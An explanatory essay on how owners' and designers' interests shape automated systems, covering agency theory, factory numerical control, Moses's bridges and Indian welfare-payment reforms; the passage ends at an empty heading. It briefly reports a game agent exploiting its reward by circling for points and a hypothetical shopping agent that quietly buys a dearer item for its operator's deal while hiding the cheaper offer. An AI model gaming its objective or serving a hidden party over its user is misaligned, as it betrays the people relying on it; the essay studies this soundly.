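# How human motives and incentives enter automated control systems through design, ownership, deployment and oversight

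## What it means for a human motive to remain in a machine

An automated control system decides or acts without a person approving each case. Examples include speed cameras that issue fines, programs that set shop prices overnight, and programs that approve or refuse benefit claims. Many such systems do work once done by officials, managers and clerks, who had their own interests. Some took bribes, some favoured friends, and others avoided any decision that might hurt their chances of promotion. Scholars of law, economics and politics disagree about what happens to such interests when a machine makes the decisions instead.

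One view is that human motives leave a system when the people do. On this view, nobody can tempt a machine, because it has no career, family or bank account. Albania's government reasoned along these lines when it presented an AI system named Diella as its minister for public procurement. *The Agency Cost Collapse*, an undated piece of advocacy for software-run firms from the Institute for Autonomous Companies, applies the argument to managers who work for a promotion instead of the company's goals and executives who pick vendors out of friendship. It cites unnamed economists for the estimate that such conduct accounts for 20 to 40 per cent of large firms' operating costs, and promises that autonomous companies will remove nearly all of that. Armour and Eidenmueller, two Oxford law professors, give a more careful version in *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2019). They write that automated decision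 processes "do not lack fidelity", so the losses that unfaithful subordinates cause should shrink, but that the discretion of the people who set up and test the systems becomes more important.

Enriques and Zetzsche (2020), on the opposing side, build on that last point. In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, they criticise the habit of comparing a supposedly perfect machine with failure-prone humans. They open with Wells Fargo, the American bank that admitted opening some 3.5 million accounts without its customers' knowledge, and ask whether software could watch a company's staff more closely than boards and regulators have. They answer that somebody inside the company still chooses the software, so the key question becomes "is the human being that selects or controls the firm's tech ..." If so, the conflict of interest passes into the technology, and overconfidence in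 the machine may make matters worse for a while. A shorter version of the argument, *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana* (2020), allows one exception: the old problem might go away if humans gave up corporate control to machines entirely, though humans would then have more pressing worries.

Both papers rely on legal and economic theory, not on measurements of firms before and after automation. The dispute also extends beyond company law, as in the political theorist Langdon Winner's claim that artefacts have politics. Settling it for a particular system requires a way to tell whether an interest still influences that system.

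### The counterfactual test

A motive is what a person or organisation wants, such as profit, power or savings. An incentive is a reward or penalty that makes some behaviour advantageous, whatever the actor wants. A motive remains in an automated system when the system's behaviour serves someone's interest and would change if that interest changed.

The second half of that definition provides a test. Suppose a supermarket chain's owner wants a low wage bill, and the chain's scheduling program puts two cashiers on the Friday evening shift. If the program would have rostered four had the owner cared most about short queues, the owner's interest in wages shaped the roster, even though the owner has never seen it and no manager drew it up. If the program would have rostered two anyway, perhaps because the shop has only two tills, the roster suits the owner by coincidence.

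Enriques and Zetzsche's question about conflicted humans helps identify where a human motive might remain in a machine, but a conflict of interest alone does not prove that one does. A manager may own shares in a software supplier and still buy the product that any disinterested manager would have bought. To meet the test, the behaviour must also depend on the interest.

An owner may have a change of heart while the program keeps running on last year's settings, without any change in its behaviour. The test should therefore suppose that whoever chose the settings, or declined to revise them, had a different interest at that moment. Competition also complicates the test. If every rival chain runs on two cashiers and a third would push the business into loss, a kind owner might end up with the same roster as a greedy one. Changing what the owner wants would then have little effect, while changing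 the reward, through a subsidy or a legal minimum of staff for example, would have a large one. The influence on the machine is then better described as an incentive than as a motive. Replacing the owner can solve a problem caused by a motive but may not solve one caused by an incentive.

The test involves varying what a person wants and observing what the machine does, so it doesn't require the scheduling program to want anything. Whether a machine could have wants of its own is a separate question, and the answer would not change the supermarket's roster.

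A similar caution applies to companies. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) describes the firm as a legal fiction that ties together contracts among individuals, and calls it an error to think of organisations "as if they were persons with motivations and intentions". "The company wants profit" is therefore shorthand. Shareholders want returns, executives have bonuses that follow the share price, and staff want to keep their jobs, and the contracts among them produce conduct that looks like the pursuit of a single aim. The shorthand is harmless as long as one can still ask which of these people would have to want something else for the machine to behave differently.

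### Four routes into a system

Human interests can enter an automated system through its objective, its ownership, the decision to deploy it, and the institutions that oversee it.

The objective is the goal that people build, train or instruct a system to pursue. In the supermarket roster, for example, somebody told the program to minimise wages, so the owner's interest shapes every shift.

An owner is whoever has the legal or practical power to change, sell or switch off the system. Ownership matters even when someone else appears to set the goal. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a customer who asks an AI shopping agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, but buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The purchase meets the customer's instruction, and the customer never learns of the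 cheaper offer. The counterfactual test shows that the deal determined the choice, because without it the agent would buy at $425. A human buying agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, the legal rule that an agent must act for the client's benefit alone. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to this duty because their standard picture includes only a user and a machine, not the company in between.

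A deployment decision is the choice of where, on whom and with what safeguards to use a system. Two towns might buy identical speed cameras and set them to the same limit. One puts its cameras outside schools and at junctions with a history of crashes. The other puts them at the foot of a long, empty hill, where drivers gather speed without noticing, to collect more fines. An engineer could not discover these different motives by examining the cameras. Armour and Eidenmueller describe a corporate counterpart, in which a parent company could place a risky activity in a fully automated subsidiary with no human directors, leaving victims of its wrongs no person there to hold to account. Avoiding liability would be a reason to deploy the software, whatever the software's goal.

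Institutional oversight means the boards, courts, auditors, regulators and legislatures that can inspect or overrule an owner. Passengers rely on it whenever they read a taxi meter. The meter computes the fare, and a city inspector checks that it does not run fast. If the taxi companies persuade the city to inspect every five years instead of every year, fast meters stay on the road for longer, even though nobody has altered a meter. Armour and Eidenmueller expect the law on human directors to change its purpose for this reason. In a self-driving company, a compulsory human director would do little to lower the firm's costs and would mainly serve to put a person in charge of watching it. Where outside oversight is missing, the owner tends to take over the role. *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI* (2019) describes how this happens. People whom an algorithm judges try to improve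 their results, which makes the algorithm less accurate, and its owner responds with rules about how they may behave, taking on a task of government and the temptations that come with it.

People who are prevented from pursuing an interest through a system's design can sometimes pursue it through deployment instead. For example, a regulator may approve all of a speed camera's software but have no say over whether the camera is placed on a hill.

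### Principals, agents and the chain of delegation

Economists have a general theory of what goes wrong when one party acts for another. Jensen and Meckling define an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principal) engage another (the agent) to perform a service and delegate some decisions to that agent. For example, a shop's owner is a principal and the hired manager is an agent. If both look after their own welfare, there is good reason to expect that the manager will not always do what is best for the owner.

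The difference costs money in three ways. The owner pays for audits, budget limits and bonus schemes, which Jensen and Meckling call monitoring. The manager may also spend money to guarantee good conduct or promise compensation for bad, which they call bonding. Even after both have spent as much as is worthwhile, the manager's decisions still differ somewhat from what would be best for the owner, and what this costs the owner is the residual loss. If audits cost 3, guarantees cost 1 and the shop still earns 4 less than it could, the total, called agency costs, is 8. The aim is to make this total small, as it is generally impossible to make it zero. Jensen and Meckling find the same problem at every level of management in firms, and in universities, unions and government bureaus.

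Agency theory takes a bleak view of people. Pepper (2019), in *What's Wrong With Agency Theory?*, objects to its premises that agents are rational, self-interested and moved only by money, and that directors are simply the shareholders' agents. Neither side of the opening dispute stresses that if clerks and managers also act from conscience, professional pride or sympathy, a machine that replaces them removes those motives along with the greed.

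Most automated systems sit at the end of a chain of such relationships. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) reports the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's suggestion that the principal-agent problem underlies everything from employment to democracy, and for a public system the chain begins with the public. The speed cameras, which gain nothing themselves, are at the end of a chain that starts with residents, who want fewer crashes. The council owns the cameras and acts for the residents, but it may also want the revenue. A developer builds the cameras and earns more when the council buys more of them. An operator runs them from day to day and gains from a strict threshold if its contract gives it a share of each fine.

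Automation removes some self-interest at the lower end of this chain. Replacing traffic officers with cameras, for example, stops officers from taking twenty pounds to ignore an offence. But the council, the developer and the operator remain, and each of their choices now affects more people. One person sets the threshold for every car in town, where two hundred officers once bent the rules in their own ways. Armour and Eidenmueller observe the same change in firms, where fewer humans take part but the discretion they keep becomes "strategic" and can affect the whole company.

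### Rewarding what can be measured

How a principal can steer an agent depends heavily on what the principal can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several parts, only some of which can be measured. Its leading example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test. In 1989, one teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her pupils the answers.

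In their model an agent divides effort among tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus rate for each unit of measured performance. If the tasks do not interfere with one another, the best bonus rate on task *i* is

α*ᵢ* = B*ᵢ* / (1 + r · C*ᵢᵢ* · σ*ᵢ*²).

Here B*ᵢ* is what a little more effort on the task is worth to the principal, r is the agent's dislike of risk, C*ᵢᵢ* is how steeply the agent's cost of extra effort rises, and σ*ᵢ*² is the random error in the measurement. The bonus should be lower when the measurement is noisier, because the noise makes the agent's pay depend partly on luck.

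When tasks compete for the same hours, an agent who can move effort freely between them will put it where the bonus is highest. If one task carries a bonus and the other cannot, because nobody can measure it, the agent drops the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a home builder who must do careful work, which is hard to measure, and finish on time, which is easy to measure. They assume that a job done with no care is worthless to the homeowner. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then makes the builder stop taking care, so the best contract pays a flat sum. They offer this as an explanation of why so many employees receive fixed wages. Fast-food chains fit the pattern. Franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, keep at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales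 or profit.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that within this amount they are willing to divide their time as the employer prefers. The flat wage works for this reason. The assumption does not hold for a machine that maximises an objective, because the machine places no value on a task with zero weight.

Suppose a system divides 10 units of capacity between a measured task *m* and an unmeasured task *u*. In a public office, *m* might be the number of files closed and *u* the care taken with each. The true values are 2√*m* and 2√*u*, so each further unit on either task adds less than the one before. The designer gives the system an objective that counts the value of *m* *w* times as much as the value of *u*. The system maximizes this objective exactly, by setting *m*/*u* = *w*².

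| Weight on *m* against *u* | *m* | *u* | Value from *m* | Value from *u* | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| 2 to 1 | 8 | 2 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 8.49 |
| 4 to 1 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 6.14 | 1.53 | 7.67 |
| *m* only | 10 | 0 | 6.32 | 0 | 6.32 |

The total falls from 8.94 to 6.32 as the weights tilt. Someone who benefits only from *m*, such as a director whose bonus depends on closed files, gains with every row, from 4.47 up to 6.32, while the people who depend on *u* lose everything. The weights reflect the interests of whoever chose them. The machine has no greed and makes no mistakes in any of the four rows, and a faster or more accurate machine would produce the same table.

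A designer with no stake in the outcome might also choose the four-to-one weights, because the office counts closed files well but keeps poor records of care. The results would still be 9.4 and 0.6. But once a usable measure of care became available, that designer would correct the weights, while the director with the bonus would find reasons to keep them.

### Why objectives leave gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that designers cannot write an objective that contains every *u* from the start, just as parties cannot write a complete contract. What economists call a complete contingent contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody writes one, because the parties cannot foresee everything, thinking and drafting cost money, and a court cannot enforce terms that depend on facts it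 cannot check. Sometimes the parties leave a matter open on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge decide when they know more.

Designers of AI systems face similar limits. They overlook side effects, they stop refining a reward when further work costs too much, and they cannot yet implement some of the goals they want. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, the system circled around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty specification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The boat's circling served nobody, so although an incomplete objective leaves room for a human motive, it does not prove that one has entered.

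Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example to show how human and machine agents differ. A person whose contract pays for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her way, even though the contract never mentions vases. She knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would feel ashamed. Courts and customs fill the gap in her contract. A robot rewarded only for boxes goes straight through the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need machines that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count that prediction against taking them. This is a research proposal, and they concede that loading a community's norms into a machine one by one would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract.

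Their account partly supports both sides of the dispute. A human agent has her own interests and needs a reason to put the principal's first, whereas an AI system starts with only the goal its designer sets, so in principle the system and designer share a purpose. But when the stated goal differs from the intended one, the system's best move may differ from the designer's. The designer then faces something like a conflict of interest, even though the system started with no interests of its own.

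How much harm follows depends partly on how capable the machine is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known cases of machines exploiting a faulty reward have been benign, and that designers can usually repair the objective afterwards. They then prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed goal defined purely by outcomes will produce disaster, because a safe goal would require the designer to convey an impractical amount of information. The proof assumes a single designer whose true preferences define success, so it doesn't address cases where the public should worry about those preferences.

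Economists have found that people sometimes leave gaps in contracts deliberately. A party who knows of an awkward contingency keeps quiet because raising it would give away valuable information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that this reason transfers neatly to machines, since designers do not bargain with their software. But councils bargain with suppliers, and suppliers with operators. A supplier that knows its camera misreads wet number plates has the same reason to keep quiet, and the resulting gap in the specification then looks like an oversight.

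Somebody must also decide what to do when a gap is found. In the economics of incomplete contracts, ownership is largely the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the standard result that this right should go to the party whose decisions on those open matters most affect the parties' joint profit. That dividing rule leaves out people who are not parties to the contract, such as the driver on the hill or the applicant whose file the office closed too soon. They depend on a court, a regulator or an election to influence whoever holds the right.

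## Machine tools: how managers' aims shaped factory automation

Applying the counterfactual test to a real machine usually means guessing what someone with different interests would have built. American factories after the Second World War offer a better case, because engineers built two working systems for automating the same machines and industry adopted only one. The historian David Noble argued that managers preferred it partly because it moved control of the work from machinists to the office. He first made this argument in an essay, *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979), and expanded it in the book *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published 1984). His work belongs to the study of the social shaping of technology, or how interests and power, as well as technical merit, determine which machines people build.

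### Two ways to automate a machine tool

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal to a required shape. In the 1940s a machinist guided it with cranks, levers and handles, and judged the cut by eye, ear and touch. Car plants could afford machinery that made one part in huge numbers, but machine tools turn out small batches of many different parts. To automate them, engineers needed a way to store the instructions for each part and swap them easily. Wartime work on aiming guns had made it feasible to build motors that could follow stored signals, but getting the instructions onto a tape was harder.

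One way to automate machine tools was record-playback, which General Electric (GE) demonstrated in 1947. A machinist cut the first part by hand while the system recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape made the machine repeat those movements to within a thousandth of an inch. Noble compares the method to a player piano that reproduces a pianist's recorded performance. Record-playback needed a skilled machinist but no computer or programmer. John Diebold, an early writer on automation, thought it made automation possible even for job shops, small firms that take on short runs of varied work.

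The other answer was numerical control, the idea of John Parsons, a Michigan subcontractor who made helicopter blades. The work began in an office, where a programmer turned the blueprint into a mathematical description of the part, then into a path for the cutting tool along as many as five axes (directions in which the tool or the table can move or turn), and finally into hundreds or thousands of instructions in a numerical code. The machine read the code from a tape. To cut a slot, the programmer had to state in advance where the cutter entered, how deep it went and how fast it travelled, all of which a machinist decides while cutting. Noble compares numerical control to the Jacquard loom of 1804, whose punched cards controlled which threads it lifted.

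### Who paid for numerical control

Parsons sold his idea to the US Air Force in 1949 and passed most of the research to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which showed a working machine in 1952. According to Noble, only one machine builder was at first interested enough to invest its own money. In 1955 Air Force officials therefore rewrote the specifications for a planned stockpile of machine tools to require numerical control. They bought or converted 105 machines when only three such systems existed, and paid aircraft contractors to install them and learn to use them. By 1959 the military had spent at least $62 million on developing the technology and getting it into factories.

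The Air Force's wishes also shaped the software. MIT's programming language, APT, could direct a tool along five axes, and the Air Force liked it because contractors who shared the language could take over one another's work if an enemy attacked. But APT needed the largest computers available and, in its early years, professional mathematicians to write the programs. Several aircraft companies had their own simpler languages that worked. Their senior managers imposed APT anyway, because the Air Force paid on cost-plus terms, covering a contractor's expenses and adding a fee. Noble estimates that APT held back simpler languages for a decade and kept small firms that could not afford it out of government work.

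Much of this can be explained without assuming that managers were hostile to machinists. A manufacturer on good terms with its workers had the same financial reason to choose numerical control as one that had just had a strike. Noble needs a different kind of evidence to show that managers' desire for control also mattered.

### The evidence that managers wanted control

He finds some of it in the timing. GE's project took shape in 1946, the year of a bitter national strike. Machinists led the union during the strike, and GE later admitted that the union had won. Lowell Holmes, the engineer in charge of the project, had been inspired by a magazine article called "Machines Without Men", which looked forward to equipment that would never ask for higher pay. Holmes recalled that nobody told the union about the project.

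Noble's interviews give more direct evidence. At a demonstration of record-playback, an engineer from a machine tool company objected that he wanted a machine to "do what I say, not what I do". Earl Troup, who helped sell GE's systems, explained that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist", including control of its speed and output. Numerical control gave that control to management, he said, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" His colleague John Dutcher had already designed an automatic grinder for Bethlehem Steel, which complained that its operators would finish only a certain number of rolls a day, perhaps eight, whatever happened. Dutcher noted that record-playback could not have solved that problem.

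The magnetic-tape control that GE sold in the 1950s could also record a machinist's movements, and early sales literature offered this as an option. Later manuals left it out, so customers were not told about it even though their equipment could still do it.

These recollections date from some thirty years afterwards, and the same engineers gave Noble other reasons for the failure. Holmes said GE had shown customers an unfinished system with some two hundred electronic tubes, which frightened manufacturers who did not understand electronics. His superior, Harry Palmer, blamed GE's policy of dealing only with machine tool builders, who did not want to make their existing designs obsolete, so the factories that might have liked record-playback never learned of it.

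Another objection is technical, and Noble concedes much of it. The Air Force wanted complex aircraft parts that required cutting along four or five axes, often in difficult materials. A recording contains only what a machinist can do by hand, and no machinist could make these cuts by hand. Record-playback also introduced small errors in both recording and playback. Noble replies that most metalworking jobs outside the aircraft industry were well within a machinist's ability. If he is right, the limits of record-playback explain why the Air Force needed numerical control but not why ordinary shops had no alternative.

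The inventor George DeVol built his first industrial robot on the record-playback principle, in which an operator guided the arm through a weld or a coat of paint and the arm then repeated it. General Motors bought one in 1961. Joseph Engelberger, who ran the company that made the robots, told Noble that managers often complained that workers would program the robots to go slowly. But describing a robot's movements mathematically was so difficult and expensive that factories bought the recordable kind despite this distrust of workers.

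Aircraft executives would probably have bought numerical control even if they had trusted their machinists completely, given the Air Force's money and the five-axis parts it wanted. Managers' wish to control labour is easier to detect where neither condition applied, as at Ford in 1972. A supervisor named Kuhn used an inspection machine to trace a model of a window regulator, and had a control tape ready in ten minutes. Ford's usual computer method could take days. The tape ran on numerically controlled machines that Ford already owned, yet the company ordered Kuhn to stop. Noble, who quotes Kuhn at length, says that managers did not want machinists to do the programming, but also that the systems engineers wanted to keep their jobs and that executives had spent a fortune on the computer method and did not want to admit a mistake.

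Managers may have wanted control only because it was profitable. Science for the People's *Technology and Productivity*, an analysis from a radical scientists' magazine, describes the choice between numerical control and conventional machining as complicated, made part by part, and ultimately dependent on profit. Noble thinks this is too simple. He found that firms rarely checked whether their new machines had earned back their cost, and that public money made checking less urgent. But owners will often buy the same machine whether they want obedience or cheap parts, so distinguishing these motives requires a case in which control cost money.

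### When a design settles a dispute

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner 1986, first published in 1980) describes such a case. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, who made reaping machines in Chicago, spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for his foundry. Unskilled labourers could operate them. The castings were worse and cost more than before, and McCormick abandoned the machines after three years. By then they had destroyed the local union of skilled moulders, which he had been fighting. An owner who cared only about good, cheap castings would have had little reason to keep the machines so long, so the case meets the counterfactual test unusually well.

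Winner uses the foundry to support the claim that a technical design or arrangement can settle a dispute within a community. McCormick's motive, however, entered through his decision to buy and install the machines. Another foundry might have bought identical ones hoping to save money. Winner's example of a motive built into the object itself is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. He writes that Robert Moses, who directed New York's public works for decades, had them built low so that twelve-foot-high buses could not pass. Poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, would then find it hard to reach Jones Beach, the public park Moses had created.

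The story became famous, but Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls it untrue, a parable that scholars passed on because it taught a lesson. In one German retelling, Moses becomes an architect and the parkways become the only roads to the beach, neither of which Winner had claimed. Joerges traces the tale to two interviews in Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. One of Moses's engineers said that Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. A regional planner remembered noticing, almost half a century after the event, how low they were, and measuring one with his arm. The planner's memory is evidence only of the bridges' height, so the claim about Moses's motive depends heavily on the engineer.

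The sociologist Steve Woolgar had already objected in 1991 that Winner treats the bridges' effect as settled when it is open to dispute. Winner gives no count of who reached the beach or how. Joerges accepts that the story has many versions but complains that Woolgar ends up discussing only texts about bridges and ignoring the physical structures. A bridge's height limits which buses can pass under it, but only historical evidence can show what Moses wanted and, as a separate question, whom he kept away. Joerges also considers the bridges Winner's only immediately plausible example of an intention built into an object. If the bridges fail as an example, Noble's machine tools become more important to the argument, because both the rejected design and the words of the people who rejected it survive.

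Winner himself does not think a bad motive is necessary. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could afford. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost by the late 1970s. People who studied the case concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner blames a long habit of research that favoured big farms. Schraube (2021), in *Langdon Winner's Theory of Technological Politics*, considers unintended effects of this kind even more politically significant than intended ones, because nobody has properly imagined them beforehand. Such effects are a poor guide to motive, though. The inventors might have built a different machine if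 they had cared more about small growers, but their indifference does not show that they planned to ruin anyone.

Winner also claims that some technologies require, or are strongly compatible with, particular forms of authority. He quotes the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who feared that safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible only in a totalitarian state. This claim is stronger than his claims about Moses, because it implies that a well-meaning owner would end up with the same hierarchy as a domineering one. Machine tools offer a partial test of this claim. If numerical control required the office to control the shop floor, every plant that adopted it should have ended up with much the same arrangement.

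### What operators did with the machines

Designers have to imagine the people who will use a device. The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich calls the result a script, the set of roles and actions that a designer writes into an object for its users. Her colleague Bruno Latour gives the example of an automatic door-closer. As Joerges recounts it, the door hinders very small and very old people, furniture removers and anyone with parcels, because its designer assumed a user with free hands and enough strength. Latour adds that such effects depend on what else is present, since a millionaire carrying boxes has the same trouble.

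Under the plan for numerical control, the operator would do little more than load the metal, press start, watch and unload. MIT's engineers reported that the operator need not rank above a junior machinist. Parsons's partner remembered them saying that they would rather have law students run the machine, because machinists would not trust the numbers and would tinker. Managers expected to hire lower-paid staff, to base pay rates on the tape's running time, and to end pacing, the workers' practice of holding output to a rate they had agreed among themselves.

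Somebody had to stand by and correct the machine because castings were rough, cutters wore down and tapes contained mistakes. John Glavin, who operated a boring mill at Westinghouse, taught himself to read the tapes after a wrong instruction threw a two-pound drill fifty feet down the shop and knocked off a helper's hat. Many firms that had tried unskilled operators gave up and raised the grade of the job. Noble concludes that, on the whole, the expected loss of skill had not happened.

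Operators also went back to pacing their work. The machines had a dial for overriding the programmed speed, which operators needed in order to make good parts. In some shops Noble saw dial after dial set at 70 or 80 per cent. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 per cent, while others locked the dials and then had trouble producing usable parts. Managers could not enforce the design's purpose without damaging production, even though the operators had changed neither the design nor its purpose.

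Later machines carried a small computer, so that an operator could correct the program on the spot. Whether operators were allowed to do so varied from plant to plant. At GE's works in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit programs, and managers often locked the controls. A machine with a faulty program on the night shift was likely to stand idle until morning. A state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, had about as many employees as Lynn, made similar products and used the same types of machine. Its operators routinely edited programs, changed the order of operations and sometimes altered a program's whole structure. When they finished a batch, they pressed a button to produce a corrected tape, which a programmer approved and filed. One programmer told Noble that he did not mind, because "the operator knows best".

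The comparison is evidence against the idea that numerical control requires central command, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that numerical control makes central command easier. A single factory, which Noble himself calls unusual even for Norway, cannot show how common operator programming was. *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), an article in the *American Sociological Review*, assumes that some workplaces let machinists program and examines how they differ from the rest. Kuttner and Fallows exchanged letters about Noble's book in the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote that big bureaucratic plants were not typical, that they held fewer than 10 per cent of the numerically controlled machines in use, and that job shops had become the main users. He had a commercial interest in saying so. But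 if he was right, the small firms that the Air Force's choices had once shut out eventually got the technology too, and found it flexible. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, objected to its implication that numerical control almost inevitably oppresses workers and strips them of skill. Noble's own evidence of operators who kept their skills supports that objection.

Kongsberg's operators won their freedom through legal rights and union agreements rather than greater skill with the controls. Norwegian law gave unions a right to information, and in 1971 the metalworkers' union hired the government's computing centre to study the new systems solely for the union. Later agreements with employers gave the union a say in decisions about technology. The Kongsberg branch also appointed a "data shop steward", a former assembly worker who examined each system that management proposed. He looked for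 features that would let managers measure individual workers or monitor the shop floor, and Noble reports that every new system had them.

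## Automation against corruption: payments in India and Diella in Albania

At Lynn and Kongsberg, the dispute was over whether machinists should keep some control of their machines. Public payments raise the same question about village officials, whose discretion is harder to defend when they use it to invent workers and pocket the wages. Anti-corruption reformers want to take that discretion away. Two large experiments in India tested whether automation can do this, and they provide the strongest evidence for the claim that machines remove self-interest.

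Both experiments concern the National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme, which promises every rural household in India 100 days of paid manual work a year. Much of its money used to go missing before it reached the workers, a loss economists call leakage. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) explain the main methods in *Building State Capacity*. If a worker has earned 100 rupees, the official who keeps the attendance register might report 150 and hand over 90, taking 50 from the government and 10 from the worker. Officials can also claim wages for nonexistent workers, known as "ghosts", or for real villagers who never worked and never learn that anyone used their names.

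### Fingerprints in Andhra Pradesh

The southern state of Andhra Pradesh used to pay wages into post office accounts. Many workers, especially those who could not read, left their passbooks with the Field Assistant, the official who also recorded their attendance. The same official could therefore report the work, withdraw the cash and decide how much to hand out.

Under the new system the state hired banks, whose contractors stationed a paying agent in each village, preferably a local woman unrelated to any village official. Workers received a smartcard that stored their fingerprints. To collect wages, a worker put the card into a device, which selected one of ten fingers at random to scan, compared the scan with the stored print and authorised the payment if they matched. It then printed a receipt.

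Muralidharan and colleagues persuaded the state to decide by lottery which subdistricts would get the system first. They compared 112 early subdistricts with 45 late ones, in an area of about 19 million people, and surveyed about 8,000 households after two years. By then only about half of payments in the early group went to people with cards. The comparison includes everyone in the early group, with or without a card, so it measures what the state achieved in practice.

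Households in the early group earned 35 rupees (24 per cent) more a week from the scheme, while the government spent no more than before. Workers also collected their wages six to ten days sooner. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that leakage fell from 30.7 per cent of spending to 18 per cent. That estimate is less certain than the others (p = 0.11), because the researchers had to scale up the official figures to account for the many households that held several job cards. A simpler measure, the gap between what the government paid on each sampled card and what the household received, fell by about 25 rupees a week.

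Most of the improvement came from a fall in claims that officials made in real people's names without their knowledge. The share of job cards with payments on record but no money received fell by 8.4 percentage points, or about a third. Once one of these villagers had a biometric card, nobody else could easily collect in her name, and officials seem to have responded by giving these villagers actual work. Complete ghosts, about 11 per cent of the listed households, did not become significantly rarer. The state kept paying people without biometric cards so that it would not cut off genuine workers whose fingerprints failed to scan, and this allowed officials to go on claiming for ghosts.

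### Automatic payments in Bihar

The northern state of Bihar automated an earlier step, the release of money to village councils. Councils used to receive an advance and request another when it ran out. Officials at two higher levels, the block and the district, had to approve each request, which took three months on average and involved bargaining. The requests did not name the workers, and councils often entered the names in the public database many months later.

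Under the reform, the council received no advance for wages. A council official entered the names of the people who had worked and what each was owed, and this automatically triggered a transfer from the state's account. Block and district officials no longer had a say in the payment. In *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020) tested the reform from September 2012 to March 2013 in an area with 33 million inhabitants. They randomly assigned 69 blocks to the new system and left 126 on the old one. One of the researchers, Santhosh Mathew, had helped to design the reform as head of the state's rural development department.

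Spending fell by 24 per cent in the reformed blocks. Banerjee and colleagues surveyed 9,670 households to check whether the scheme had provided less work. They found no decline in the number of people who said they had worked, and perhaps a small rise. Only about 3 per cent of households had worked in the scheme during those months, so the survey is imprecise, but it rules out a fall as large as the one in the official records.

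The researchers also compared millions of names in the scheme's database with a census, and estimate that ghost workers fell by 5 per cent. This decline is too small to explain the whole drop in spending, but the method misses real people who lend their names to false claims. Village and block officials also had to declare their assets, and in the year after the trial the median declared was at least 14 per cent lower in the reformed areas. Corrupt officials may understate their assets, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the survey.

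The villagers gained little. Workers waited longer for their wages, partly because banks let small payment requests pile up and partly because council officials put off the trip to the office where they entered the data. The savings went to the central government, which funded the scheme. The reform in Andhra Pradesh also reduced theft, but there the money that officials lost went to the workers.

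### Why less money went missing

The reforms fit a common explanation for such results less well than they seem to. According to that explanation, fewer people handle the money, so fewer can take a share.

In Bihar only the village official could steal directly. His superiors demanded a share before they approved his next advance, and village heads estimated that these demands took 21 to 30 per cent of the scheme's spending. Suppose the village official can steal 100 rupees by inventing a worker, and his superiors take 60. He then risks dismissal for 40 rupees. If the reform removes the superiors, he keeps all 100 and has more reason to steal. Banerjee and colleagues therefore call the effect of removing officials theoretically ambiguous.

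They attribute the fall in theft mainly to the list of names. The new system gave the state the names before it paid, so an auditor could soon look for the workers. Under the old system, an auditor might arrive a year after the work, when a villager had moved away or forgotten the details. Councils reported fewer workers but not fewer days per worker, which fits what an audit visit can expose, since an auditor can quickly establish that somebody does not exist but will struggle to prove that she worked eight days and not ten. In the three months after the trial, 10 per cent of audits in the reformed blocks found irregularities, compared with 5 per cent elsewhere.

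In Andhra Pradesh the number of intermediaries hardly changed. Money that used to pass through district offices, subdistrict offices and post offices now passed through banks, contractors and paying agents. Everyone in a converted village was paid faster, with or without a card, so the new organisations probably explain the faster payment. Leakage, however, fell only among households with cards. The state did not assign cards at random, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment, but it suggests that the fingerprint check prevented theft by stopping the Field Assistant, who still reported the work, from collecting the pay.

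By the counterfactual test, both systems removed a motive from a particular decision. A district officer in Bihar, whether greedy or honest, would have had no influence over the release of wages. But officials still wanted the money and pursued it by other means.

### How officials fought back

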